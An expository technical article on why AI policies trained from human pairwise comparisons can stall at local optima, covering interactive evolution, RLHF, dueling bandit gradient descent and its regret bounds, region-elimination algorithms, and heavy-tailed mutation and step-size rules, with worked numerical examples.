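# Local optima when AI policies are trained on human judgments of which behaviour is slightly better

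## The training loop and the ways it can stop improving

Training from human comparisons can improve an AI system without a written formula for good behaviour. A person, called the evaluator, judges which of two behaviours of the system is better, and the training procedure changes the system to behave more like the preferred one. A second model can take the person's place. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its behaviour, and is usually a neural network.

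In its simplest form, the procedure is a loop that starts from the policy's current behaviour, called the incumbent. A computer makes a slightly altered version of it, called the candidate. The evaluator sees both and picks one. If the evaluator picks the candidate, the policy moves toward it and the new behaviour becomes the incumbent. Otherwise, the policy stays where it was. Either way, the computer then makes another candidate.

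The method is attractive because nobody needs to know in advance what the best behaviour looks like. But the loop only compares the current behaviour with similar ones. When all of those are worse, the policy has reached a local optimum and stops improving, even if a very different behaviour would be much better.

### From eye tests to backflips

In an eye test, the optometrist shows two lenses, asks which is clearer, then compares the better one with another. Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, used the same routine to adjust how a robot arm hands an object to a person. Thirty volunteers tuned five settings one after the other: the speed of the arm, the three coordinates of the handover point, and the force needed to pull the object free. Each setting had roughly ten possible values. The procedure first compared the two ends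 of the range, then compared the winner with the midpoint. After that it moved one step at a time, comparing the volunteer's last choice with a new option. It continued in the same direction if the volunteer preferred the new handover and reversed if not. It stopped tuning a setting when the two options were less than a step apart, or when the volunteer had chosen the same option four times in a row. The whole process took about 19 comparisons and 10 to 12 minutes.

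Computer scientists have run such loops since the 1980s under the name of interactive evolution, a search in which candidates mutate and a person, rather than a formula, selects which ones reproduce. It goes back to a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Nine whole-number genes determined the shape of a branching line drawing, a "biomorph". Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that the parent appeared in the middle of the screen among its slightly mutated offspring, and the user clicked on the one to breed from. Bullock (2006) points out in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that the computer makes all the variants and the person only chooses among them. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers, on subjects from computer graphics to the fitting of hearing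 aids. Researchers still use the idea. In *Diffusion Crossover* (2026), repeated selection of preferred pictures steered an image generator from a mixed set of furniture to L-shaped sofas in seven generations. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) reran Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from one another's creations, with vision-language models choosing in place of the visitors.

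*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended training on human comparisons to large neural-network policies. One policy learned to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 human judgments given in less than an hour. While the policy acted in the simulation, the evaluator watched pairs of clips of its movement, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. At the same time, a second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the policy trained to score well on the predictions.

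This is more elaborate than the bare loop. Neither clip is formally the incumbent, and because of the reward model, the evaluators only had to judge less than 1% of what the policies did. But both clips still come from the policy's own behaviour, which matters for local optima because evaluators never see a movement that the policy never produces. Developers who train language models on preferences use the same components.

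### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. To test whether this choice hurt performance, they also trained the reward model on exact scores. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the reward model had trouble fitting them. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

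Some qualities have no natural scale, and *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* gives the taste of food as an example. Yue and Joachims (2009) make the same point about search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. It is unclear how anyone would establish that a page of results is worth 5.6 to a user, but if the engine mixes two rankings into one list, the user's clicks indicate which ranking was more useful. People can also compare results after they run out of ways to describe what they want. According to *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), users whose written prompts have stopped improving a picture can still reliably pick the picture closest to what they have in mind.

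A comparison also lets the evaluator notice things that a formula leaves out. In *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017) had an expert compare each new run of a fusion machine with a reference run, because no single number captured both the quality of the plasma and the safety of the equipment. The team set out to keep the plasma stable for longer, but during the search the operator saw brief rises in the plasma's total energy and began to select for those instead. A score fixed at the start would have kept rewarding stability. The best run had an ion temperature of 680 electronvolts, against 370 in a typical one, and for a while the plasma gained more heat than it lost, which had never happened before in that machine.

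Comparisons don't show how good either option is in absolute terms. An evaluator who has preferred the incumbent to twenty candidates in a row has not said whether the incumbent is good.

### The value landscape

Picturing quality as height makes it easier to see where the loop stops. The height of behaviour x is v(x), the value that the evaluator would assign to it. The values of all possible behaviours form the value landscape. The evaluator never states v(x), so the training procedure receives only verdicts. The perturbation size, d, is the distance between a candidate and the incumbent.

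A behaviour is a local optimum at perturbation size d if no change of size d or less improves it, but a better behaviour exists further away. Larger changes can sometimes improve a behaviour that is a local optimum for small ones, so the statement "the policy is at a local optimum" is incomplete without the size of the changes tested. The worse behaviours between a local optimum and a better behaviour are called a valley.

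The landscape also depends on who is judging. In the racing game Enduro, a policy has to pass other cars, which it rarely manages by random exploration. Christiano and colleagues found that the policy learned slowly when an automatic judge compared clips by game score. Human evaluators tended to favour any progress toward passing a car, so they rewarded small improvements that barely changed the score. The policy trained on their judgments did better than a comparable algorithm trained on the real score.

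Verdicts are noisy, and a link function describes the noise: it turns a difference in value into the probability that the better behaviour wins. The usual choice is the logistic function:

P(candidate wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(candidate) − v(incumbent))))

If the two values are equal, the candidate wins half the time. If the candidate is better by 1, it wins 73% of comparisons, and if it is better by 3, about 95%. A candidate that is worse by 1 still wins 27%. One unit of value is therefore the gap at which the better behaviour wins 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other. In their experiments they allowed for a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people make mistakes even on obvious cases. The worse clip then has at least a 5% chance of winning,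 however large the gap.

A small landscape is enough to show the trap. Let the possible behaviours be the whole numbers from 0 to 10, with these values:

| Behaviour x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v(x) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The policy is at behaviour 2, which has a value of 3. Each candidate is one step away, and for now the evaluator makes no mistakes. The only candidates are behaviour 1, with a value of 1.5, and behaviour 3, with a value of 2, so both lose to the current behaviour. The policy therefore stays at behaviour 2 permanently and never crosses the valley, behaviours 3 to 6, to reach behaviour 10, which has a value of 10.

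The verdicts don't distinguish behaviour 2 from behaviour 10, the true best, because every candidate loses to the incumbent at both. A rule that ends training after the incumbent wins four times in a row, like the one in the handover experiment, would therefore end it at 2 as readily as at 10. Gupte and colleagues had some protection because they started each setting by comparing the two ends of a range of about ten values. A neural network has far too many possible behaviours to survey this way.

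Yue and Joachims's dueling bandit gradient descent is a formal version of the loop. They avoid local optima by assuming that the utility function v is strictly concave, so it has only one peak. Whether real evaluators' preferences have this shape is an empirical question.

### Four causes of a plateau

A plateau is a stretch of training in which measured quality stops rising. A local optimum is one of at least four possible causes, and a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another.

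One way the loop can stop improving is by reaching a true local optimum, as in the example. More verdicts, or more careful ones, do not help, because the verdicts are already correct. Escaping the optimum requires candidates from the far side of the valley, or a procedure that temporarily accepts worse behaviour. Baltz and colleagues let a new run replace the reference when the expert rated the two "about the same", and they write that this keeps the search from getting stuck at local maxima. That seems too strong. Accepting ties lets a search move between settings that are about equally good, but a belt of clearly worse settings would still stop it unless one of the procedure's occasional large jumps cleared the belt.

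The local optimum a policy moves towards depends partly on how often each candidate behaviour is produced. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, simulated evolving populations of Dawkins's biomorphs in which two improvements were possible, one better than the other. Over a range of parameter values, the lesser improvement took over the population first if random mutation produced it more often.

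Training can also plateau while improvement is still possible, because the differences between candidates are too small for the evaluator to see. By the logistic formula, a candidate that is better by 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss without a great many repetitions. After the tuning, Gupte and colleagues asked their volunteers to tell their own handover from a variant with one setting changed by one or two steps. Guessing would score 0.5. The volunteers scored 0.75 when the speed differed, 0.58 for the force and 0.53 for the location. Gupte and colleagues took this as evidence that people could recognise their own settings. The speed result supports that, but the volunteers were barely above guessing for location, so the last few steps of tuning it may have been close to random.

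Takagi treats outputs that a user cannot tell apart as equal, so the search can end anywhere within an area of such outputs. That is reasonable for a single picture, but less so where many improvements too small to see would add up to a visible one. The remedy is to show larger differences, collect several verdicts on the same pair, or make the behaviour easier to judge. When Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train a policy for the Atari game Qbert, it never got past the first level, and they suspect that the short clips were too confusing to evaluate.

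Sometimes variation destroys gains as fast as selection makes them. The best-documented case is DarwinTunes, an experiment that bred short loops of music for 2,513 generations using ratings from 6,931 listeners (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, *Evolution of music by public choice*, 2012). The program recombined and mutated the best-rated loops, then removed the parents from the population. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the music's appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. The researchers estimated where appeal would be highest based on two traits, the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm, and the loops had not reached that point. The most likely reason was that the offspring differed too much from their parents. Recombination may have split up genes that worked well together, or the structures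 that made a loop pleasant may have been too delicate to survive mutation.

Larger changes, which can free a policy from a local optimum, would probably have made DarwinTunes worse. It needed less disruptive variation, or some way of keeping what it had. The version of Picbreeder that Earle and colleagues rebuilt includes exact copies of the parents in every new generation, so they survive a bad batch of mutants. The bare loop also protects the current policy from bad changes, as long as the evaluator does not mistake a damaged candidate for a better one.

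The last possibility is that the comparisons run out. The fusion machine could make a run about every eight minutes, or at most 60 a day, and the entire search used 150 runs to explore a space of some 20 adjustable quantities. People also tire, and Takagi puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. If a curve goes flat because the judging has stopped, we can't infer anything about the landscape from it. The remedy is more judgments, from additional evaluators or from a reward model that predicts them, though even a thousand more would not help at behaviour 2 in the example.

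## How a comparison becomes a step, and what is guaranteed

Dueling bandit gradient descent, which Yue and Joachims published in 2009, specifies how a single verdict changes a policy. It represents a policy as a list of n numbers, such as the weights a search engine gives to n features of a web page. Each policy is then a point in n-dimensional space, and the perturbation size d is an ordinary distance in that space.

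### One pass through the loop

Each pass has four steps:

1. The computer picks a direction at random, with all directions equally likely.
2. It creates the candidate by going a distance d from the incumbent in that direction. If this leads outside the allowed range of settings, it takes the nearest allowed point.
3. The evaluator compares the candidate with the incumbent.
4. If the candidate wins, the incumbent moves in the same direction by a second distance, γ (gamma). If it loses, the incumbent stays where it is.

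The perturbation size d has to be large enough for the evaluator to notice a difference. The step γ is usually much smaller, because one verdict is weak evidence and a random direction is rarely very good. In the best web search run of Yue and Joachims, d was 1 and γ was 0.01, so the incumbent moved only a hundredth of the way toward each winner, and a single wrong verdict did little harm.

The evaluator approves a candidate at distance d, but the policy moves to a point at distance γ, which nobody has evaluated. That point is probably also an improvement on a steady slope, but it may be worse than the incumbent at the edge of a valley. So unlike the bare loop, this procedure can make a policy worse even when every verdict is correct.

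### Why the average step points uphill

A single verdict contains little information about which direction is better, but the average over many verdicts contains a lot. In one dimension, for example, if candidates on the right win 70% of the time and candidates on the left win 40%, the average step is half the difference, or 0.15γ to the right.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, proved a general version of this. Let f be any function of position, u a random direction of length 1, and F(x) the average of f over all points within distance d of x. Then:

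average of f(x + d·u) · u = (d/n) × gradient of F at x

The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the slope in that direction. The formula therefore relates samples taken at distance d to the slope of a smoothed landscape, in which each point's height is the average height over a ball around it.

The one-dimensional case shows why this works. When a window from x − d to x + d slides slightly to the right, the average height inside it changes only because the window gains a little at its right end and loses a little at its left end. The slope of the average is therefore (f(x + d) − f(x − d)) / (2d), which depends only on the heights at the two ends. In more dimensions, the window becomes a ball and the ends become its surface, where the candidates are.

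Yue and Joachims apply the formula to the probability that a candidate beats the current incumbent. The procedure therefore climbs a smoothed map of win probabilities, which changes whenever the incumbent moves, rather than a smoothed map of v. This matters for distant peaks, because a candidate that is better by 3 already wins 95% of its comparisons, and one that is better by 10 can hardly win more often. A very large improvement within reach therefore attracts the policy only slightly more than a good one.

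The formula of Flaxman and colleagues holds for landscapes with any number of hills, and smoothing can remove a local optimum. In the table of eleven behaviours from the previous section, a policy at behaviour 2 gets stuck when d is 1. Suppose instead that d is 5, γ is 1 and the evaluator makes no mistakes. The right-hand candidate is behaviour 7, whose value of 4 beats the incumbent's 3. The left-hand candidate would be −3, so the computer uses behaviour 0, which loses. The policy moves to behaviour 3, where the right-hand candidate is behaviour 8. The right-hand candidate keeps winning until the policy reaches behaviour 10, and the left-hand one never does better than a tie. On the way, the policy passes through behaviour 5, which has a value of 0.

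This works so well because the example has only two directions, one of which leads across the valley. In hundreds of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to whichever one crosses the valley. If the best behaviour sits on a hill much narrower than the ball, smoothing can erase that hill too.

### The regret bound

Yue and Joachims measure performance by regret. For each of the two policies in a comparison, they take the probability that the best possible policy would beat it and subtract one half. They then add the two results. If the best policy would win 75% of the time against both, that round adds 0.5 to the regret. They prove that after T rounds the expected total is at most:

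2λ · T^(3/4) · √(26·R·n·L)

Here R is the radius of the space of policies, L is the fastest rate at which the win probability can change with distance, and λ is a correction that approaches 1 as T grows.

The average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. If the number of dimensions doubles, keeping it the same takes four times as many. The constants are also large. No round can add more than 1 to the regret, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1 per round. With 367 dimensions and R and L both equal to 1, that takes about 1.5 billion comparisons. The bound is more useful for describing the trend than for guaranteeing the result of a real training run.

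The proof assumes that v is strictly concave, which means v has only one hill. The behaviours better than the incumbent then form a convex region that contains the best behaviour. The uphill direction at the incumbent therefore always points at least partly toward the best behaviour. If v had two hills, that direction could point away from the best behaviour, so the theorem is no evidence that the procedure escapes local optima.

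The recommended settings also depend on this assumption. To obtain the bound, d must shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4) and γ in proportion to T^(−1/2) as T, the planned number of comparisons, grows. Shrinking d helps on a single hill if there are enough comparisons, because smoothing there only blurs the peak, but on a landscape with several hills it reduces the smoothing that might have merged them.

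Later work still assumes a single hill but relaxes other assumptions. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) allows almost any link function and does not require the algorithm to know it exactly. The paper bounds the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best value, which is a more direct goal than low regret. The bound grows as ε^(−4p), where p measures how flat the link function is near zero. For the logistic function p is 1, so the bound is again 16 times larger when the error is halved. If the evaluator's preference grows only with the cube of a small difference, p is 3 and the bound grows as ε^(−12).

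Even search ranking, the original application, falls outside the 2009 theorem. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting*, consider rankers that score each page by a weighted sum of its features. Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged, so there are infinitely many equally good policies, and v cannot have the unique peak that strict concavity requires. Shrinking the weights of two rankers of different quality brings them arbitrarily close together without changing the difference in quality, so no finite L can limit how fast quality changes with distance. Yue and Joachims avoided the scaling problem in their experiment by keeping the weights on a sphere, but the theorem also requires a convex space, and a sphere is not convex.

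### What the simulations found

Yue and Joachims first tried the procedure on five invented value functions in a 50-dimensional ball of radius 10. The logistic formula determined the winner of each comparison. They multiplied the perturbation size by a factor between 0.6 and 3 and measured the average regret. A random policy would have had a regret of about 1.

| Factor applied to d | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
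|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, first function | 0.465 | 0.398 | 0.334 | 0.303 | 0.415 |

The other four functions also had their lowest regret at one of the middle factors. When d is small, the verdicts are nearly random. When d is large, the ball covers too much of the landscape, and the candidates are often bad, which adds to the regret.

A comparison method that received the exact probability of winning, instead of a single verdict, performed about the same, so reducing the feedback to one bit made little difference here. But all five functions have a single peak, so the experiment tested how fast the procedure climbs and could not show whether it would escape a local optimum.

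The second experiment was more realistic. The policy was a list of 367 weights, used to rank about 50 web pages for each of 1,000 search queries. The pages and their relevance labels came from a real search engine, but Yue and Joachims simulated the users. A formula scored both rankings from 0 to 1, giving the most credit for relevant pages near the top. The simulation then drew a winner at random, with better odds for the higher score. The best setting of d was 1. This is a large change to the policy, turning its list of weights by roughly 45 degrees on a sphere of radius 1.

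After 10 million comparisons the policy scored about 0.595. A ranking support vector machine, a standard method that learns from labels on individual pages, scored 0.612. The ranking score has local optima even after smoothing, so the policy may have been stuck in one. It may also have needed more comparisons, or learned less because each comparison showed only which whole ranking won. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

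Oosterhuis and de Rijke came closer to separating them. They ran a million simulated searches at a time on three public datasets from commercial search engines. In one condition, they replaced the verdict inferred from clicks with an exact calculation of which ranking was better for the current query. On data from the search engine Istella, this raised the final score from 0.554 to 0.584. A different method, which learns from clicks on individual pages and adjusts the weights directly, reached 0.592. On all three datasets, exact verdicts closed most of the gap between the two methods, but not all of it.

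Better judging was therefore not enough, and comparing more candidates in each round did not help in the long run either. Oosterhuis and de Rijke report that versions with more candidates learn faster at first, but that the ordinary version catches up after about 30,000 searches. A local optimum would produce this result, since extra candidates at the same distance from the incumbent would all lose. But γ stayed the same size throughout, so the policy may instead have been moving around a good solution without settling on it. Each "exact" verdict also covered only one query, so a ranker that won could still be worse overall.

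### Stationary points

Without the assumption of a single hill, most results guarantee only that the policy will reach a stationary point, where the slope is zero or, in practice, smaller than some tolerance ε. The top of every hill, however low, is a stationary point, and so is the floor of a valley. A smooth curve through the eleven values in the example would have stationary points near behaviour 2, with a value of about 3, and near behaviour 5, with a value of about 0, although the best value is 10.

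Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, analyse almost the same loop, except that the policy also moves away from a candidate that loses. They show that the average slope at the points visited decreases as T^(−1/2) until it reaches a floor, which is set by the noise in the evaluations and does not fall with more comparisons.

The derivation also helps explain why middle perturbation sizes did best in the simulations. One error term grows in proportion to the perturbation size d, because the landscape curves away from the slope at the incumbent over longer distances. Another grows in proportion to 1/d, because noise hides small differences. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) describes this second effect as a key difficulty of learning from noisy comparisons. The final rate in the 2025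 paper omits the first term, which does not disappear at the fixed d used in its theorem, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than it looks. The accompanying simulation tuned a single number in a controller, starting close to the known optimum, so it doesn't show how good a stationary point is likely to be.

Two papers appear to disagree about how many more queries a method needs when it receives comparisons instead of scores. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025) studies a method in which the evaluator ranks a batch of random candidates, and the policy moves toward the best quarter of them and away from the worst quarter. The number of queries needed to reach a stationary point grows as n/ε², the same as for methods that receive numerical scores. But *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and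 Saadi, 2026) finds that learning from comparisons takes about n times as many queries as learning from noisy scores. It also proves that when noise in the verdicts dominates, every comparison-based method needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as n², even on some landscapes with a single hill.

The two results assume different kinds of noise. In Ye's model, all the candidates in a batch share the same random draw, as if a user judged them all on the same query. The ranking remains informative even when the candidates are very similar. Chayti and colleagues use a link function, so verdicts on similar candidates are nearly random. The second model is probably closer to how a person judges small differences in behaviour.

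A faster approach is possible if the evaluator never makes a mistake. In *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to work out both the direction of the slope and how the slope changes from place to place. Using this curvature allows better steps, and their method needs about n²/ε^1.5 comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is fewer than n/ε² only when n is smaller than 1/√ε. At a tolerance of 0.0001, that means fewer than 100 dimensions, so the method has no advantage for a large neural network.

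They also point out a limitation of the whole approach. Comparisons show which of two points is higher but not by how much, so in general comparisons cannot establish that the slope at a given point is small. The theorem guarantees that the procedure visits a stationary point at some stage, but doesn't identify which one. As a practical substitute, they suggest keeping the best point visited, which comparisons can identify. So when a training run has gone flat, the comparisons alone can't confirm that the policy is at a stationary point.

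These guarantees cover only stationary points because finding the global optimum is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody expects an efficient method that works on every landscape. Some problems are much easier. In matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table, a point that passes a somewhat stricter test than zero slope can be globally optimal. Local optima would hardly matter if landscapes of human preference had this property, but none of these theorems shows whether they do.

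### Comparing whole regions

A policy can avoid getting trapped at a local optimum if the search does not follow a slope. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption of a single hill with the much weaker assumption that v is Lipschitz, meaning that value changes no faster than some known rate across the space. Sampling behaviours from a small region then gives an upper bound on how good any other behaviour in that region can be.

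The algorithm treats the space of behaviours as a cube and works in rounds. In each round it keeps one behaviour as a fixed reference. It draws random behaviours from a region, has each compared with the reference, and records how often they win. If a region does so badly that even its best behaviour could not be the overall winner, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, it cuts the region into smaller cubes and tests each of those. The best small cube supplies the reference for the next round.

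The algorithm needs a fixed reference because a region whose behaviours win 60% of their comparisons may be excellent or poor, depending on the opponent. Using the same opponent for every region makes the win rates comparable across the whole space. Because every round restarts from the full cube, a poor reference doesn't confine the search to the area around it. Sharma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never discards the region containing the best behaviour, however many valleys surround it.

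The algorithm was tested in two dimensions. In the main experiment, it started with a reference deliberately placed far from the optimum and reached the right area in all 50 runs of 100 million comparisons. That landscape had only one peak, so a local method could have climbed it too. A more relevant test had two peaks in different parts of the square, with values of 1 and 0.97, and the reference moved to the higher one. A slope-following method with a small d could not be relied on to do this, because it would climb whichever hill it started on.

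The drawback is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving a cube along each of its n dimensions produces 2^n smaller cubes, or 4 in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and about 10^15 in fifty. The first cuts are also the least useful, because large regions contain too much variety to rule out. With the logistic link and the published elimination rule, the algorithm has practically no chance of discarding anything until the cubes have an eighth of the original edge length. By then there are 64 cubes in two dimensions and more than a billion in ten. With a budget of 100 million comparisons, the algorithm would use nearly 19,000 on each cube of that size, for a total of about 1.2 million in two dimensions and 20 trillion in ten.

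The formula for regret does not fully show how many comparisons this takes. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows as T^((z+1)/(z+2)), where z is the zooming dimension. It measures how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover the nearly optimal behaviours grows as the balls shrink. For a single sharp peak, z is 0 and regret grows only as the square root of T, more slowly than the T^(3/4) in the bound for dueling bandit gradient descent. If z is 10, halving the average regret takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. Even when z is 0, the algorithm still has to work through the large early cubes, whose number depends on n.

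Asking the evaluator for scores would not remove the difficulty. Sharma and colleagues show that, when the link function is a straight line, any algorithm for comparisons can be converted into one for noisy scores, with exactly twice the regret, by scoring both behaviours and declaring the higher one the winner. Known limits on searching with scores therefore apply to comparisons too, and the new algorithm matches them apart from logarithmic factors. The search needs many comparisons largely because so little is known about how quality varies between behaviours. If all we know is that nearby behaviours are similar, a better optimum could be in any region that nobody has sampled.

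## How different the compared behaviours should be

Searching the whole space of policies takes far too many comparisons when a policy has more than a few adjustable numbers. The candidate is therefore usually an altered copy of the current policy, and someone has to choose how much to alter it. Small changes can leave the policy stuck at a local optimum, because the evaluator rejects the slightly worse versions that lie between it and a better policy. Large random changes can skip over those versions, but they usually break something that already works, so the evaluator rejects the result.

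### Jumping over the valley

In the landscape of eleven behaviours, the policy is stuck at behaviour 2, which has a value of 3. If value changes linearly between whole-numbered behaviours, the nearest equally good point across the valley is 6.5, so the policy needs a jump of more than 4.5. A jump of 4 lands on behaviour 6, which has a value of 2 and loses to behaviour 2, as does a jump of 1.

Suppose that every candidate is exactly 6 away, equally likely to be to the left or the right, and that the policy moves all the way to a winning candidate. (Dueling bandit gradient descent escapes instead by smoothing the landscape and taking small steps.) A jump to the left lands outside the range and counts as a loss. A jump to the right lands on behaviour 8, which has a value of 6. The evaluator prefers it 95% of the time, by the logistic formula, so the policy escapes after about 2.1 comparisons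 on average.

Real policies can change in many more than two directions. If only one direction in 100 leads across the valley and candidates in the other 99 always lose, the average rises to about 105 comparisons, but the volunteers who tuned the robot handover gave only about 19 each. In a large neural network, the share of useful directions is probably much smaller than one in 100.

Jumps of 6 get the policy out of the local optimum, but they can't take it to the best behaviour. From behaviour 8, a jump of 6 leads either back to behaviour 2 or out of the range, so a policy that only makes jumps of this size never reaches behaviours 9 and 10, which are better. It needs a large change to cross the valley and then smaller ones, here two steps of size 1, to reach behaviour 10.

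### When several changes have to come together

Sometimes a better plan requires several changes at once, each of which makes things worse on its own. Suppose a behaviour has n yes-or-no features, and the better plan differs from the incumbent in k particular ones. To make a candidate, the computer flips each feature independently with probability p. The chance that the candidate is the better plan is:

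p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

The first factor is the chance of flipping all k features that need to change, and the second is the chance of not flipping any of the others. A higher p raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when p = k/n, which means the computer flips k features on average.

With 20 features and three necessary changes, finding the better plan takes about 19,100 trials on average at a rate of 1/20, and about 4,700 at the best rate, 3/20. Christiano and colleagues collected 900 judgments in less than an hour for their backflip. At that pace, 19,100 comparisons would take about 21 hours and 4,700 about five, even if the evaluator recognised the better plan the first time it appeared.

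Choosing the best flip rate has a limited benefit. There are 1,140 ways to pick three features out of 20, so even a computer that always flipped exactly three would need 1,140 trials on average. With 200 features there are 1.3 million ways, and independent flips at the best rate take about 5.8 million trials. If someone knows enough to reduce the number of features that can vary, doing so would save far more comparisons than adjusting the rate.

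### Mixing small changes with a few large ones

The usual advice in evolutionary computing is to set p to 1/n, which changes one feature on average. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* that this advice may be fitted too closely to simple test problems with a single hill. They study jump functions, artificial landscapes with one valley, where a behaviour is a string of zeros and ones. Its value rises with the number of ones until only k are missing, then drops sharply, but the string of all ones has the highest value. A search quickly reaches the edge of the valley and then has to change exactly the k missing positions at once.

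For long strings, the best rate makes the jump about e × (k/e)^k times faster than a rate of 1/n does, where k is the number of changes the jump needs. The speedup is 3.7 times for three changes and about 15,000 times for eight. The higher rate slows down the easy part of the climb, but the jump takes so much longer than the easy part that this hardly matters.

Nobody knows k in advance, so Doerr and colleagues draw a new rate for every candidate. The computer picks a whole number α between 1 and n/2, with probability proportional to α^(−β), and then flips each feature with probability α/n. They call this mutation heavy-tailed because large values of α are uncommon but not extremely rare. With 20 features and β = 1.5, α is 1 in about half the trials and 10 in about 1.6% of them. A fixed rate of 1/20 changes exactly eight features about three times in a million trials, while the heavy-tailed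 version does so in about 2% of trials.

The table applies the formula to a behaviour with 20 features. It gives the average number of trials needed to make one particular combination of changes.

| Changes needed | Rate 1/20 | Rate 3/20 | Rate 8/20 | Heavy-tailed, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 146 | 41,000 | 78 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 4,700 | 92,300 | 10,400 |
| 8 | 47 billion | 27 million | 700,000 | 5.8 million |

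Heavy-tailed mutation is not the fastest for any of the three jumps, but each fixed rate is far slower than the best option for at least one of them. Doerr and colleagues prove that with β = 1.5, the slowdown of heavy-tailed mutation relative to the ideal rate grows only about linearly with k. In their experiments with eight necessary changes and strings of 20 to 150 positions, it was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard rate.

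Jump functions are a severe test because only one behaviour across the valley is better. Doerr and colleagues also analyse a problem where many are better. In one version, 20 people are split into a team of three and a team of 17, and everyone on one team works with everyone on the other. The task is to select as few people as possible so that every working pair includes someone selected. The best answer is the team of three, but a search can get stuck on the team of 17, because adding a person makes the selection larger and dropping one leaves some pairs with nobody selected.

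To escape, a candidate has to add all three members of the small team and drop any three or more of the 17. A mutation rate of 1/20 produces an acceptable candidate about once in 159,000 trials, and heavy-tailed mutation produces one about once in 120. Large changes are therefore much more promising when the region beyond the valley is wide.

Heavy-tailed changes are less promising in a space with many dimensions and few good behaviours. According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), the waiting time for a jump of k changes grows as n^k for any fixed k, with or without heavy tails. Doerr and colleagues cite earlier work on continuous settings, which found that heavy tails help only if the large changes happen within a few dimensions and those dimensions contain the good solutions. Otherwise a long random jump is too unlikely to land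 on anything better. This could well be true of a neural network's weights.

### Adjusting the size during training

Instead of mixing sizes, a computer can adjust the perturbation size according to how often candidates win. The best-known method is the one-fifth success rule, which Ingo Rechenberg published in 1973 and other researchers discovered independently. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) explains that perturbations should get larger if more than a fifth of candidates beat the incumbent, and smaller if fewer do.

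*Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains that very small changes succeed often but gain little, while very large ones rarely succeed because they overshoot the optimum, so the best size lies in between. The success rate of one fifth is a compromise between the best rates on two test landscapes, the round "sphere" and the narrow "corridor", neither of which has a valley to cross. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) traces the figure to the sphere alone.

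The rule has several versions. The one in *Modellierung und Simulation der Dynamik von Fussgängerströmen* (2026), a German work on simulating pedestrian crowds, counts successes over ten trials. It multiplies the perturbation size by 0.85 if there are fewer than two successes and divides it by 0.85 if there are more than two. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) instead adjusts the size after every trial, and each success enlarges it enough to offset the shrinkage from four failures.

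This works very well on a single hill. Near the top, changes of constant size would mostly overshoot, but the rule makes them smaller as the policy approaches. In *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013), the size of the changes and the distance to the optimum shrink at the same rate, so the policy keeps getting closer. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* shows that the rule also corrects a starting size that is much too small or too large. "Global" in that title means that the search converges from any starting point, not that it finds the best behaviour overall.

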